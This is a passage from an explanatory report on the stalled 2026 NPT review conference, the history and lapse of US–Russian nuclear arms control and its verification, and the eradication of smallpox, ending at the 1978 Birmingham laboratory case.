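The drafts grew weaker, most of all on disarmament. According to the United Nations, negotiators removed or softened references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a halt to making fissile material for weapons, along with criticism of larger and newer arsenals and stronger wording on binding promises not to attack members without the bomb. They also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely, which had tied the 1995 extension to the promise of disarmament. Chatham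 House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five for forcing out any call to begin negotiations. The last draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue". The other members kept their support for the test ban in the text, over strong American opposition.

Iran was the immediate obstacle. The final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on this line (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear plants. Viet judged that there was no consensus and never put the document forward. The United States then tried to save the part on improving the review process, but Russia and China opposed separating it from the rest.

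Disputes over a single region had also blocked agreement at the previous two conferences. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to passages on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. That would make agreement easier, but members were promised the Middle East plan as part of the deal to extend the treaty in 1995, so dropping it would break another promise.

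Agreement would not have repaired much. Members agreed on disarmament steps in 2000 and 2010, and the nuclear states left many of them undone. The failure of the 2026 draft is therefore less worrying than its contents, which show that the five nuclear states would no longer repeat in writing what their predecessors had accepted.

Six months later, divisions remained over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), an analysis for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date and announced no arms control talks.

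### Can the treaty work while its legitimacy weakens?

So far the NPT has kept nearly all its members, though Wan fears that it could fade into irrelevance. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda calls it "not broken, but bent". Even members that resent its terms have practical reasons to stay. They want their neighbours under inspection, and NTI's *Risky Business* warns that the treaty's rules and institutions would be extraordinarily hard to rebuild.

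Resentment does more damage when members must agree to something new. The Additional Protocol, for example, is voluntary. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has not signed the protocol. Egypt has refused it while Israel remains outside the NPT. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so unfairness may not be its only reason. But the five nuclear powers in the NPT are in a weak position to dismiss complaints of unfairness while they are not negotiating disarmament.

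## What limited the superpowers' arsenals, and why did the limits lapse?

The two largest nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), negotiated arms limits for much of the NPT's life. They kept to some agreed cap on their long-range nuclear weapons from 1972 until February 2026, apart from a gap around 1990.

### The hotline and the first test ban

The earliest agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for emergencies. The "hotline" used a pair of teleprinters because written messages were harder to misunderstand than speech. It did not limit weapons, but the American president used it during the Middle East war of 1967 to explain what his fleet was doing.

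That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground blast from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. Tests in the open air spread radioactive debris that each side could collect from outside the other's territory, so the ban on those tests needed no inspectors. The treaty is still in force. It greatly reduced fallout, but the two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, all of them underground.

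### Counting launchers from space

In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their nuclear forces but reached no agreement. Eight years later they agreed to a similar proposal in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to better spy satellites.

The SALT agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. Launchers were a poor measure of destructive power, but satellites could photograph them. Workers dig a silo in the open over many months, and only a few shipyards can build a missile submarine. Warheads fit under the nose of a missile or inside a shed, where satellites can't count them.

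The agreement also gave legal protection to spying from space. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means", and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. A joint commission met in private to discuss anything that looked suspicious.

The limit applied to launchers, and both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile, so they could add warheads without exceeding it. By the late 1970s the United States had 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. These counted as 1,046 launchers but carried about 6,600 warheads.

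The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day. It limited each side to two sites with 100 defensive missiles each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The reasoning was that if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles, and in a crisis either might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses this treaty to show that governments seek disarmament, stability and an advantage over the other side, often all at once.

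In 1983, satellites photographed the clearest violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences against countries with few missiles, such as North Korea.

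A second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, would have limited each side to 2,250 launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments still largely kept to its terms until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these rode on trucks that could move at night, so satellites could not keep count of them. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, while inspectors watched. The treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads, and both could reuse the nuclear material.

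The inspection rules nearly prevented the treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union rejected as spying. American officials then worked out what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft and radar in American factories and, according to Coe and Vaynman, concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections either.

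The final treaty let inspectors visit listed sites and keep a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, also made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20. Inspectors used a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted one worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors at missile bases could measure neutrons instead. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their radiation patterns differed.

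The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019, also objecting that China had many missiles of this kind and faced no limit on them.

### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads. It mostly counted warheads by assuming that every missile of a given type carried the number negotiators had assigned to that type, such as ten. A follow-on treaty to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles never took effect, because Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. A short 2002 treaty set lower warhead limits but had no inspection rules of its own.

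New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not in use. The two sides now counted the warheads actually on each missile, but they counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. An American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 50 B-52s would count as 50 warheads but could carry 1,000. Negotiators accepted this partly because bombers do not normally fly with nuclear weapons and are too slow for a surprise attack.

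Twice a year each government sent the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and the owner had to report moving one to another base or scrapping it. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 such notices.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice but named the base only after landing. Officers at a missile base told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, the crew took off its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

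Random checks of single missiles could reveal widespread cheating. If a tenth of a country's missiles carried extra warheads, one check would have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, and ten checks would have a 65 percent chance. A country could hide a few extra warheads with fairly little risk of being caught, but a few would make little difference to a force of 1,550 warheads.

| Agreement | What it counted | Limit for each side | How each side checked | How it ended |
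|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | 1,710 American; 2,358 Soviet | Satellites | Ran out in 1977; both sides went on observing it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defensive missiles and their sites | 200 at two sites, then 100 at one | Satellites | United States withdrew, 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and bombers | 2,250 | Satellites; limits on coding missile test signals | Never in force; abandoned 1986 |
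| INF, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | None allowed | Satellites; inspections until 2001 | United States withdrew, 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Missiles and bombers, with assumed warheads | 1,600, with 6,000 warheads | Satellites, inspections, missile test data | Expired, 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed missiles and bombers, and their warheads | 700, with 1,550 warheads | Satellites, data exchange, 18 inspections a year | Expired, 2026 |

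### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. New START could be extended only once, by up to five years, and President Biden extended it by the full five years in early 2021. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the Washington defence institute CSBA, some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on talks about weapons the treaty left out, such as Russia's short-range nuclear arms and new kinds of missile.

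In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites during the war in Ukraine. He also complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and then asking to inspect them. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, but it stopped sending data, and the United States stopped sending most of its own. In the last full data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420.

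New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had turned down Putin's proposal that both sides keep to its limits for another year. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", as IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty After Expiry of New START Pact* (2026) reports.

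Some critics think the United States should have abandoned such treaties sooner. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the United States tends to protect the process of arms control and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This fits the INF Treaty, which the United States left five years after accusing Russia of violating it. It fits the last years of New START less well, since the United States responded to Russia's suspension by withholding data. Rejecting Putin's offer also meant giving up a limit on Russia, though the limit would have been hard to verify without inspections.

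### The search for a successor

American officials discussed a wider treaty with the Russians in Geneva on 23 February 2026 and planned to meet the Chinese the next day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site. The three governments' demands conflict. The United States wants China in the next treaty. China, which has about 620 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make deep cuts first. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account.

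Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), describes the dialogue in one sentence, without numbers. Xi also proposed a system for communicating in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. In Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit To Decide* (2026), an analyst at the International Crisis Group says China avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations that it considers unfair.

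The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations were under way in December and that the five nuclear powers in the NPT have held a regular dialogue since 2010 without concrete results. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles while the United States and Russia negotiate a new agreement. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but confirming that no warheads had been added would require inspectors.

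### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, forbids every nuclear explosion, including those underground. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and nine of them have not. The American Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

An international organisation in Vienna already runs most of the treaty's planned network of 321 monitoring stations. Seismic stations detect ground tremors, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, and other sensors detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Explosions and earthquakes leave different seismic traces because an explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove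 that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six North Korean tests. The first, in 2006, had a force of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT, but a station in northern Canada still picked up radioactive xenon from it two weeks later.

A much smaller explosion, or one muffled by a large underground cavern, could still escape notice. Once in force, the treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site. It was not in force when an American diplomat accused China of secret tests in February 2026, so there was no agreed way to send inspectors. Even so, no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

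### Why agreements are rare

Governments often pay for arms races that an agreement could have prevented. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the risks of inspection, since inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to attack the country or outbuild it. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government could always prove its honesty by letting the other side look. As early as 1951, the CIA warned that thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets.

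Their mathematical model has two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out a small discount for future benefits, this means

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for keeping the agreement, G is what the cheater gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The cheater loses the reward if the other side detects the work or if the finished weapon becomes known.

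Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 15, G is 100 and k is 1. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, and the expected loss is at least that large only if τ, the chance of detection, is at least 0.56. The two sides can do without inspectors, as they did in SALT, if satellites alone provide a 60 percent chance of detection, but they need them if satellites provide only 30 percent.

The other condition sets an upper limit on access. With too much access, the inspecting side learns so much that it would do better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the agreement. An agreement is possible if the inspected country can safely allow enough access for 70 percent detection, but not if it can safely allow only enough for 40 percent, even though both sides would gain from an agreement.

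Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in other periods. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how few weapons it had. In the 1990s Iraq mostly obstructed inspectors at sites connected to Saddam Hussein's personal security, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Putin's complaint about the bomber bases also fits the pattern. American inspectors had visited Russian bases for years under New START, but the visits looked more dangerous to Moscow once the United States was arming its enemy.

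The theory is harder to test than these cases suggest, because the danger of inspection is largely a matter of opinion. Soviet leaders decided that INF inspections were safe at about the time they decided they wanted the treaty, so they may have judged the inspections safe because they wanted the treaty. Vaynman later gave politics a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement*. She argues that upheaval inside a rival country, such as the changes under Gorbachev, makes its intentions less certain, and that this uncertainty can make an agreement with strict inspection worth the risk. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

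New agreements with strong inspection have become rarer still. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 treaties in an Uppsala University database and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START. These figures are rough, since they come from a two-day research event, and the article groups SALT with the inspected treaties although SALT relied on satellites. But the drop from 17 to none is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain. Several older agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, are still working.

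### Did the treaties change anything?

Sceptics say that governments agree to give up only weapons they do not want. SALT I supports this view, because the United States had stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, five years before it agreed to a freeze. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance over other states, which also suggests that the treaties served aims they already had.

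The number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, but much of the decline came from decisions that the treaties did not require. The treaties in the table limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads, and none required anyone to destroy a warhead. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty and no inspection. The decline is therefore weaker evidence that the treaties worked than its size suggests.

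But the violations and withdrawals are evidence against the sceptics' view, because a government has no need to break or leave a treaty that forbids only what it doesn't want. The treaties held governments back from some things they wanted, until one of them wanted those things badly enough to leave. The Soviet Union wanted the radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the United States wanted missile defences that the ABM Treaty had ruled out for 30 years. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including hundreds of modern ones.

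Wolfsthal (2020) makes the more modest claim in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. One likely reason is that governments have less need to prepare for the worst when they know the size of a rival's force. That knowledge is now shrinking. Kristensen and Korda note that the end of New START has removed official data on deployed American and Russian weapons from public debate.

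The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. That rise came before New START expired, so the expiry cannot have caused it. Both countries could now deploy more warheads from storage without making new ones. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes Kristensen and Korda's figures, estimates that the United States has about 1,930 in reserve and Russia about 2,604.

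SIPRI expects American and Russian deployments to rise in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). American supporters of a larger force say they are responding to China, which New START never covered, so the loss of the treaty may not explain the increase if it comes.

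## How was smallpox eradicated?

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox while they were negotiating over missiles. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign to WHO's World Health Assembly. The Assembly was meeting in Minneapolis, so he opened with a line from Thomas Jefferson, who had predicted in 1806 that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

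### A Soviet proposal without American money

The historian Manela explains Zhdanov's reasoning in *A Pox on Your Narrative*. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Countries free of smallpox had to keep paying for vaccination as long as the disease survived anywhere, so Zhdanov thought a worldwide campaign would be cheaper. He offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year and predicted success within a decade.

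WHO's first director-general had made a similar proposal in 1953, but member states rejected it as too complicated. In 1959 the Assembly adopted the Soviet version unanimously but gave it no special funds. The United States was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria and thought the Soviet Union could join that campaign if it wanted to help. Smallpox was still endemic in 59 countries with about 60 percent of the world's people, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. WHO's smallpox program had one medical officer in Geneva, four or five staff in the field, and $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

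The American position changed in the mid-1960s. The malaria campaign was failing, and American experts now saw smallpox as a more promising target. The Vietnam War was also damaging the country's reputation, and President Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that the United States could cooperate. In May 1965 he announced that it would work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975.

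Marcolino Candau, WHO's director-general since 1953, was a malaria specialist who feared a second public failure after malaria. In 1966 he asked for $2.4 million a year for smallpox, as part of an unusually large increase in WHO's budget. Manela thinks he expected the rich countries to object, since he offered to cut the smallpox money when they did. Developing countries voted for the full amount anyway, and the budget passed by the narrowest margin of any in WHO's history. Participants disagreed about Candau's motives, and Isao Arita, who later ran the programme, remembered him as defending it. The "intensified" programme began in January 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist on loan from the CDC.

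### Why two rivals cooperated

Each superpower had its own reasons to take part. The Soviet Union wanted to stop imported cases and raise its standing in WHO, which it had boycotted for most of the previous decade. The United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on smallpox control at home, according to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*. American officials also told domestic sceptics that disease and poverty bred communism.

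Manela gives further reasons why the cooperation lasted. Once leaders in Washington and Moscow had approved the programme, they gave it little attention and left it to doctors and mid-level officials who shared a faith in modern medicine. Neither government could easily use it to pressure poorer countries, as Johnson had done with food aid to India. WHO also took the credit, which neither superpower would have given to the other.

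Soviet officials had wanted a Russian in Henderson's job, but in 1967 their delegation's leader told him that they had checked him out and would support him. Henderson tried to keep disputes private, so when some Soviet vaccine proved substandard, he raised the problem discreetly with Moscow. Manela thinks that Henderson's memoirs make the relationship sound smoother than it was. The relationship also required only limited trust, since the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon at the same time.

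Smith (2020), in *A Healthy Dose of Realism*, goes further, crediting the superpowers with the whole achievement and describing WHO as too weak to do more than powerful states tell it to. The 1966 vote counts against this, because the United States and France tried to cap the budget and lost. Smith is more convincing about resources, since WHO could not have run the campaign without American money and Soviet vaccine.

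### Who paid

The campaign cost about $300 million, and roughly a third of that was international aid, according to Healio's *Pivotal strategies in smallpox eradication* (2013). The countries that had smallpox paid most of the rest. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter in WHO's official history of the campaign, breaks down the aid by donor.

| Source | Contribution, 1967–1979 | Vaccine and staff |
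|---|---|---|
| WHO's regular budget | $33.6 million | About 50 smallpox staff in 1967, later more than 100 |
| United States | $25.0 million | More than 190 million doses given directly to countries; over 100 technical staff |
| Sweden | $15.7 million | Mostly cash, for India and Bangladesh |
| Soviet Union | $8.8 million | More than 1.4 billion doses given directly from 1958 to 1979; nearly 300 million more through WHO |
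| Other donors | $17.5 million | Vaccine from more than 20 countries |
| Countries with smallpox | About $200 million | Most of the 150,000 field workers; by 1971, about 250 million doses a year |

The table understates the Soviet share. Donors valued the vaccine they gave at an average of $17 per thousand doses, while production in industrialised countries cost $30 to $40. At that cost, the 1.4 billion doses that the Soviet Union gave directly would have been worth $42 million to $56 million, though it gave some of them before 1967.

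The eradication program remained short of money almost until it ended. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, Henderson wrote that funds for the work there would run out in April or May.

### What made smallpox vulnerable

*Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the official history, lists the features of smallpox that helped eradication. The virus had no animal host and no long-term human carriers, and people infected without symptoms did not pass it on. Anyone who could spread smallpox therefore had a rash that a villager could recognise from a picture. Survivors were immune for life. Vaccination left a scar, so assessors could check vaccination teams' claims by looking at people's arms.

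Older liquid vaccine spoiled in the heat. Freeze-dried vaccine was a powder that vaccinators mixed with liquid just before use, and it had to remain potent after four weeks at 37°C. In 1967 WHO discovered that much of the vaccine in use did not meet its standards. It sent advisers to the laboratories and had two reference laboratories test samples. By 1971 every national programme except Brazil's was using vaccine that met the standards.

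The forked needle came into use in 1968. It held a drop of vaccine between its two prongs, and the vaccinator pricked the skin with it several times. A vial that had been enough for 20 to 25 people now served about 100. The needles cost $5 per thousand, teams could sterilise and reuse them, and a villager could learn to use them in 10 to 15 minutes.

### How many people must be immune?

At first, WHO relied on mass vaccination, with a target of 80 percent of the population. The reasoning behind such a target is simple. Suppose one patient infects R other people on average when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each patient infects only R × (1 − p) people. The disease dies out if this number is below 1, which means that

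p > 1 − 1/R

For smallpox, R, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune, was often about 5. An outbreak therefore shrinks when more than 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent, of people are immune. At 90 percent immunity, 100 cases lead to 50, then 25. At 60 percent, each patient infects two others on average, and new cases keep doubling.

In crowded parts of Asia, smallpox kept spreading even where vaccinators reported reaching the target. R was probably higher there, because patients met more people. If R is 10, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Some people also received vaccine that did not work. If one dose in ten fails, vaccinating 80 percent of people protects only 72 percent. Births also lower the share of people who are immune. If unvaccinated infants replace 4 percent of the population each year, 80 percent immunity falls to about 65 percent in five years.

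The formula also assumes that people mix evenly. Suppose a tenth of a city's residents live in a slum where 35 percent of people are immune, while 85 percent are immune elsewhere. The city's average is 80 percent, but if slum residents mainly meet one another, each patient there still infects more than three people when R is 5. An outbreak of this kind occurred in 1967 in Abakaliki, a largely vaccinated town in eastern Nigeria, where 30 of the 32 cases were members of a church that refused vaccination.

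### Finding the cases

The alternative was to find cases and vaccinate the people around them. Smallpox spread slowly enough for this to work, mostly through close contact and with about two weeks between one patient's illness and the next. The vaccine could prevent the disease even when given a few days after exposure. Workers isolated each patient, usually at home, traced the patient's contacts, and vaccinated them and their neighbours. This raised immunity to almost 100 percent in the few places where the virus was present, without having to reach everyone else.

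In December 1966, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for a mass campaign. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then sent vaccinators to the affected villages and to places that infected people were likely to visit. By his account, transmission in a region of about 12 million people stopped within about six months, although fewer than half of them had been vaccinated. Civil war cut off the region in July 1967, which limited further checks. Across western and central Africa, where teams combined this method with mass vaccination, 17 of 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years.

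*Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) argues that a handful of American visionaries get too much credit for surveillance and containment, which American accounts often present as a CDC invention that spread from Africa to the world. The evidence supports this criticism. Zhdanov suggested in 1958 that countries unable to make vaccination compulsory could find and isolate patients instead, as the English city of Leicester had done in the nineteenth century. Live History India's *India's War on Smallpox* describes how an Indian doctor, A. Ramachandra Rao, used surveillance and containment to stop smallpox in Madras State.

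First, the campaign had to find the cases. Countries reported about 132,000 worldwide in 1967, according to Fenner's *Smallpox and its eradication* (1988), the official history. WHO later estimated the true number at 10 to 15 million, so governments had reported only about one case in 100. In many countries, clerks compiled the figures long after the cases occurred, and nobody acted on them.

India had been running mass vaccination since 1962. In the autumn of 1973 it began sending tens of thousands of health workers from village to village to look for smallpox, and the first searches in two northern states found about 10,000 unreported cases. *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter in the official history, calls the first half of 1974 the programme's "darkest months". India recorded about 188,000 cases that year, partly because it was looking for them. It recorded only about 1,400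 in 1975, and India's last case occurred that May.

From 1974 WHO also set standards for this work. Teams were to find 75 percent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and begin containment within 48 hours of finding them. No new case was to appear more than 17 days later. India's success is strong evidence for the method, but it does not show that the method was enough by itself, because earlier vaccination had already protected many people and Sweden gave India more than $9 million between 1974 and 1976.

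Bangladesh eliminated smallpox in 1970, but refugees returning from India after the war of independence brought it back in 1972. *Smallpox Eradication in Bangladesh, 1972–1976* (Foster, Hughes and colleagues, 2011) counts 225,000 cases and 45,000 deaths over the next four years. The last person to catch the severe form of smallpox naturally was Rahima Banu, a young girl on Bhola Island, who developed the rash in October 1975.

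### The last case and the proof

The milder form survived in Ethiopia, where vaccinators used helicopters to reach scattered settlements during a civil conflict. They contained the last outbreak there in August 1976, but by then the disease had spread to Somalia, which recorded about 3,200 cases in 1977. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the town of Merca, caught it after riding in a car with two infected children to show the driver the way. His rash appeared on 26 October 1977. He recovered and was the last person to catch smallpox naturally.

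Governments would not stop vaccinating until they were sure the disease was gone. WHO required at least two years of careful searching after the last known case, long enough for nearly 50 successive infections if the virus was still spreading. Such a chain would have been hard to miss, since almost every infected person had a visible rash.

Rewards helped keep people looking for cases. An eight-year-old girl received 250 taka for reporting Rahima Banu's illness. In 1978, WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case anywhere in the world. Assessors asked villagers whether they had heard of the reward. They also checked that health workers were reporting chickenpox, which looks similar to smallpox, because a district that reported no suspicious rashes was probably not searching.

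WHO required outside confirmation that a country was free of smallpox. It sent commissions of independent experts to countries that had recently had the disease, and they examined records and made their own checks in the field. A global commission then reviewed the evidence for the whole world, including countries such as China, which had been outside WHO until 1972. The global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted its finding in May 1980.

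### Vaccination by force

The historian Paul Greenough found that in 1973–1975, American doctors working for WHO in South Asia bullied local health officials and had people vaccinated by force. Lawrence Brilliant, one of the American doctors, described in 1978 how he had led a team that broke into a tribal leader's home in Bihar at night. The man believed he had a religious duty to refuse, and the team vaccinated him after a violent struggle. *Ethical Dilemmas in Global Vaccine Cooperation and Countermeasures*, a paper by scholars at China's naval medical university, quotes another vaccinator in South Asia: "When they locked their doors, we broke down their doors and vaccinated them."

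That vaccinator defended himself by saying that his team could not let people die needlessly. Henderson largely denied that there was a problem. In 1972 he wrote to an Indian colleague that most stories of resistance came from lazy health officers who needed an excuse. Brilliant's account shows that he was wrong, at least in some places. But force seems to have been unusual. Manela found no broad movement against vaccination anywhere in the campaign, and Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* describes coerced vaccination as uncommon even in South Asia.

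Many people had understandable reasons to refuse vaccination. A study in Dahomey (now Benin) and Togo found that traditional beliefs did not predict resistance well, and Manela attributes resistance more to distrust of governments and outsiders. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* connects people's suspicion of smallpox workers in India with the coercive family planning campaign the country was running at the time.

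The best defence of compulsion is that someone who refused vaccination during an outbreak could infect the neighbours. That risk justifies some pressure in an infected village, but not necessarily breaking into homes. Isolating the household until the danger had passed would also have limited its members' freedom, but without assaulting them. Greenough accepts that force helped contain the disease in the short term. He thinks the resentment it caused may have harmed later vaccination campaigns, which is plausible but hard to measure.

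### Why malaria survived

The malaria campaign, which began in 1955, had more money and stronger American support from the start than the smallpox campaign. It cost more than $2 billion, about seven times as much, but WHO gave up the goal of eradicating malaria worldwide in 1969. The campaign did rid some countries of the disease, including several in Europe.

Mosquitoes carry malaria from person to person, so the campaign against it relied on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and heavier use made the resistance spread. No malaria vaccine existed. People can also carry the parasite without looking ill, so searchers could not find everyone who might pass it on. Those who recovered could catch malaria again because infection does not give lasting immunity.

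Better management also helped eradicate smallpox. Before 1967, officials in the smallpox programme measured progress by the number of vaccinations, and some countries reported vaccinating half their people every year while the disease continued to spread. Henderson's programme counted cases instead, which showed when a method was failing. Counting cases could not have made up for the lack of a malaria vaccine, but it helps explain why smallpox declined so quickly after 1967, when its vaccine had already existed for 170 years.

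The failed malaria campaign also made it harder to raise money for smallpox. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, decided not to back another eradication campaign and gave only about $428,000, all of it before 1973.

Smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated. CSIS reports that the polio campaign, which began in 1988 and was meant to finish by 2000, has cut cases by 99.9 percent at a cost of more than $18 billion. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms but can still pass it on, so health workers cannot find every outbreak by looking for sick people.

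## Who kept the smallpox virus, and has it stayed contained?

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker fell ill with the disease, and she died a month later. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England and worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the smallpox virus. Her mother caught the disease from her and recovered. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, took his own life during the outbreak.

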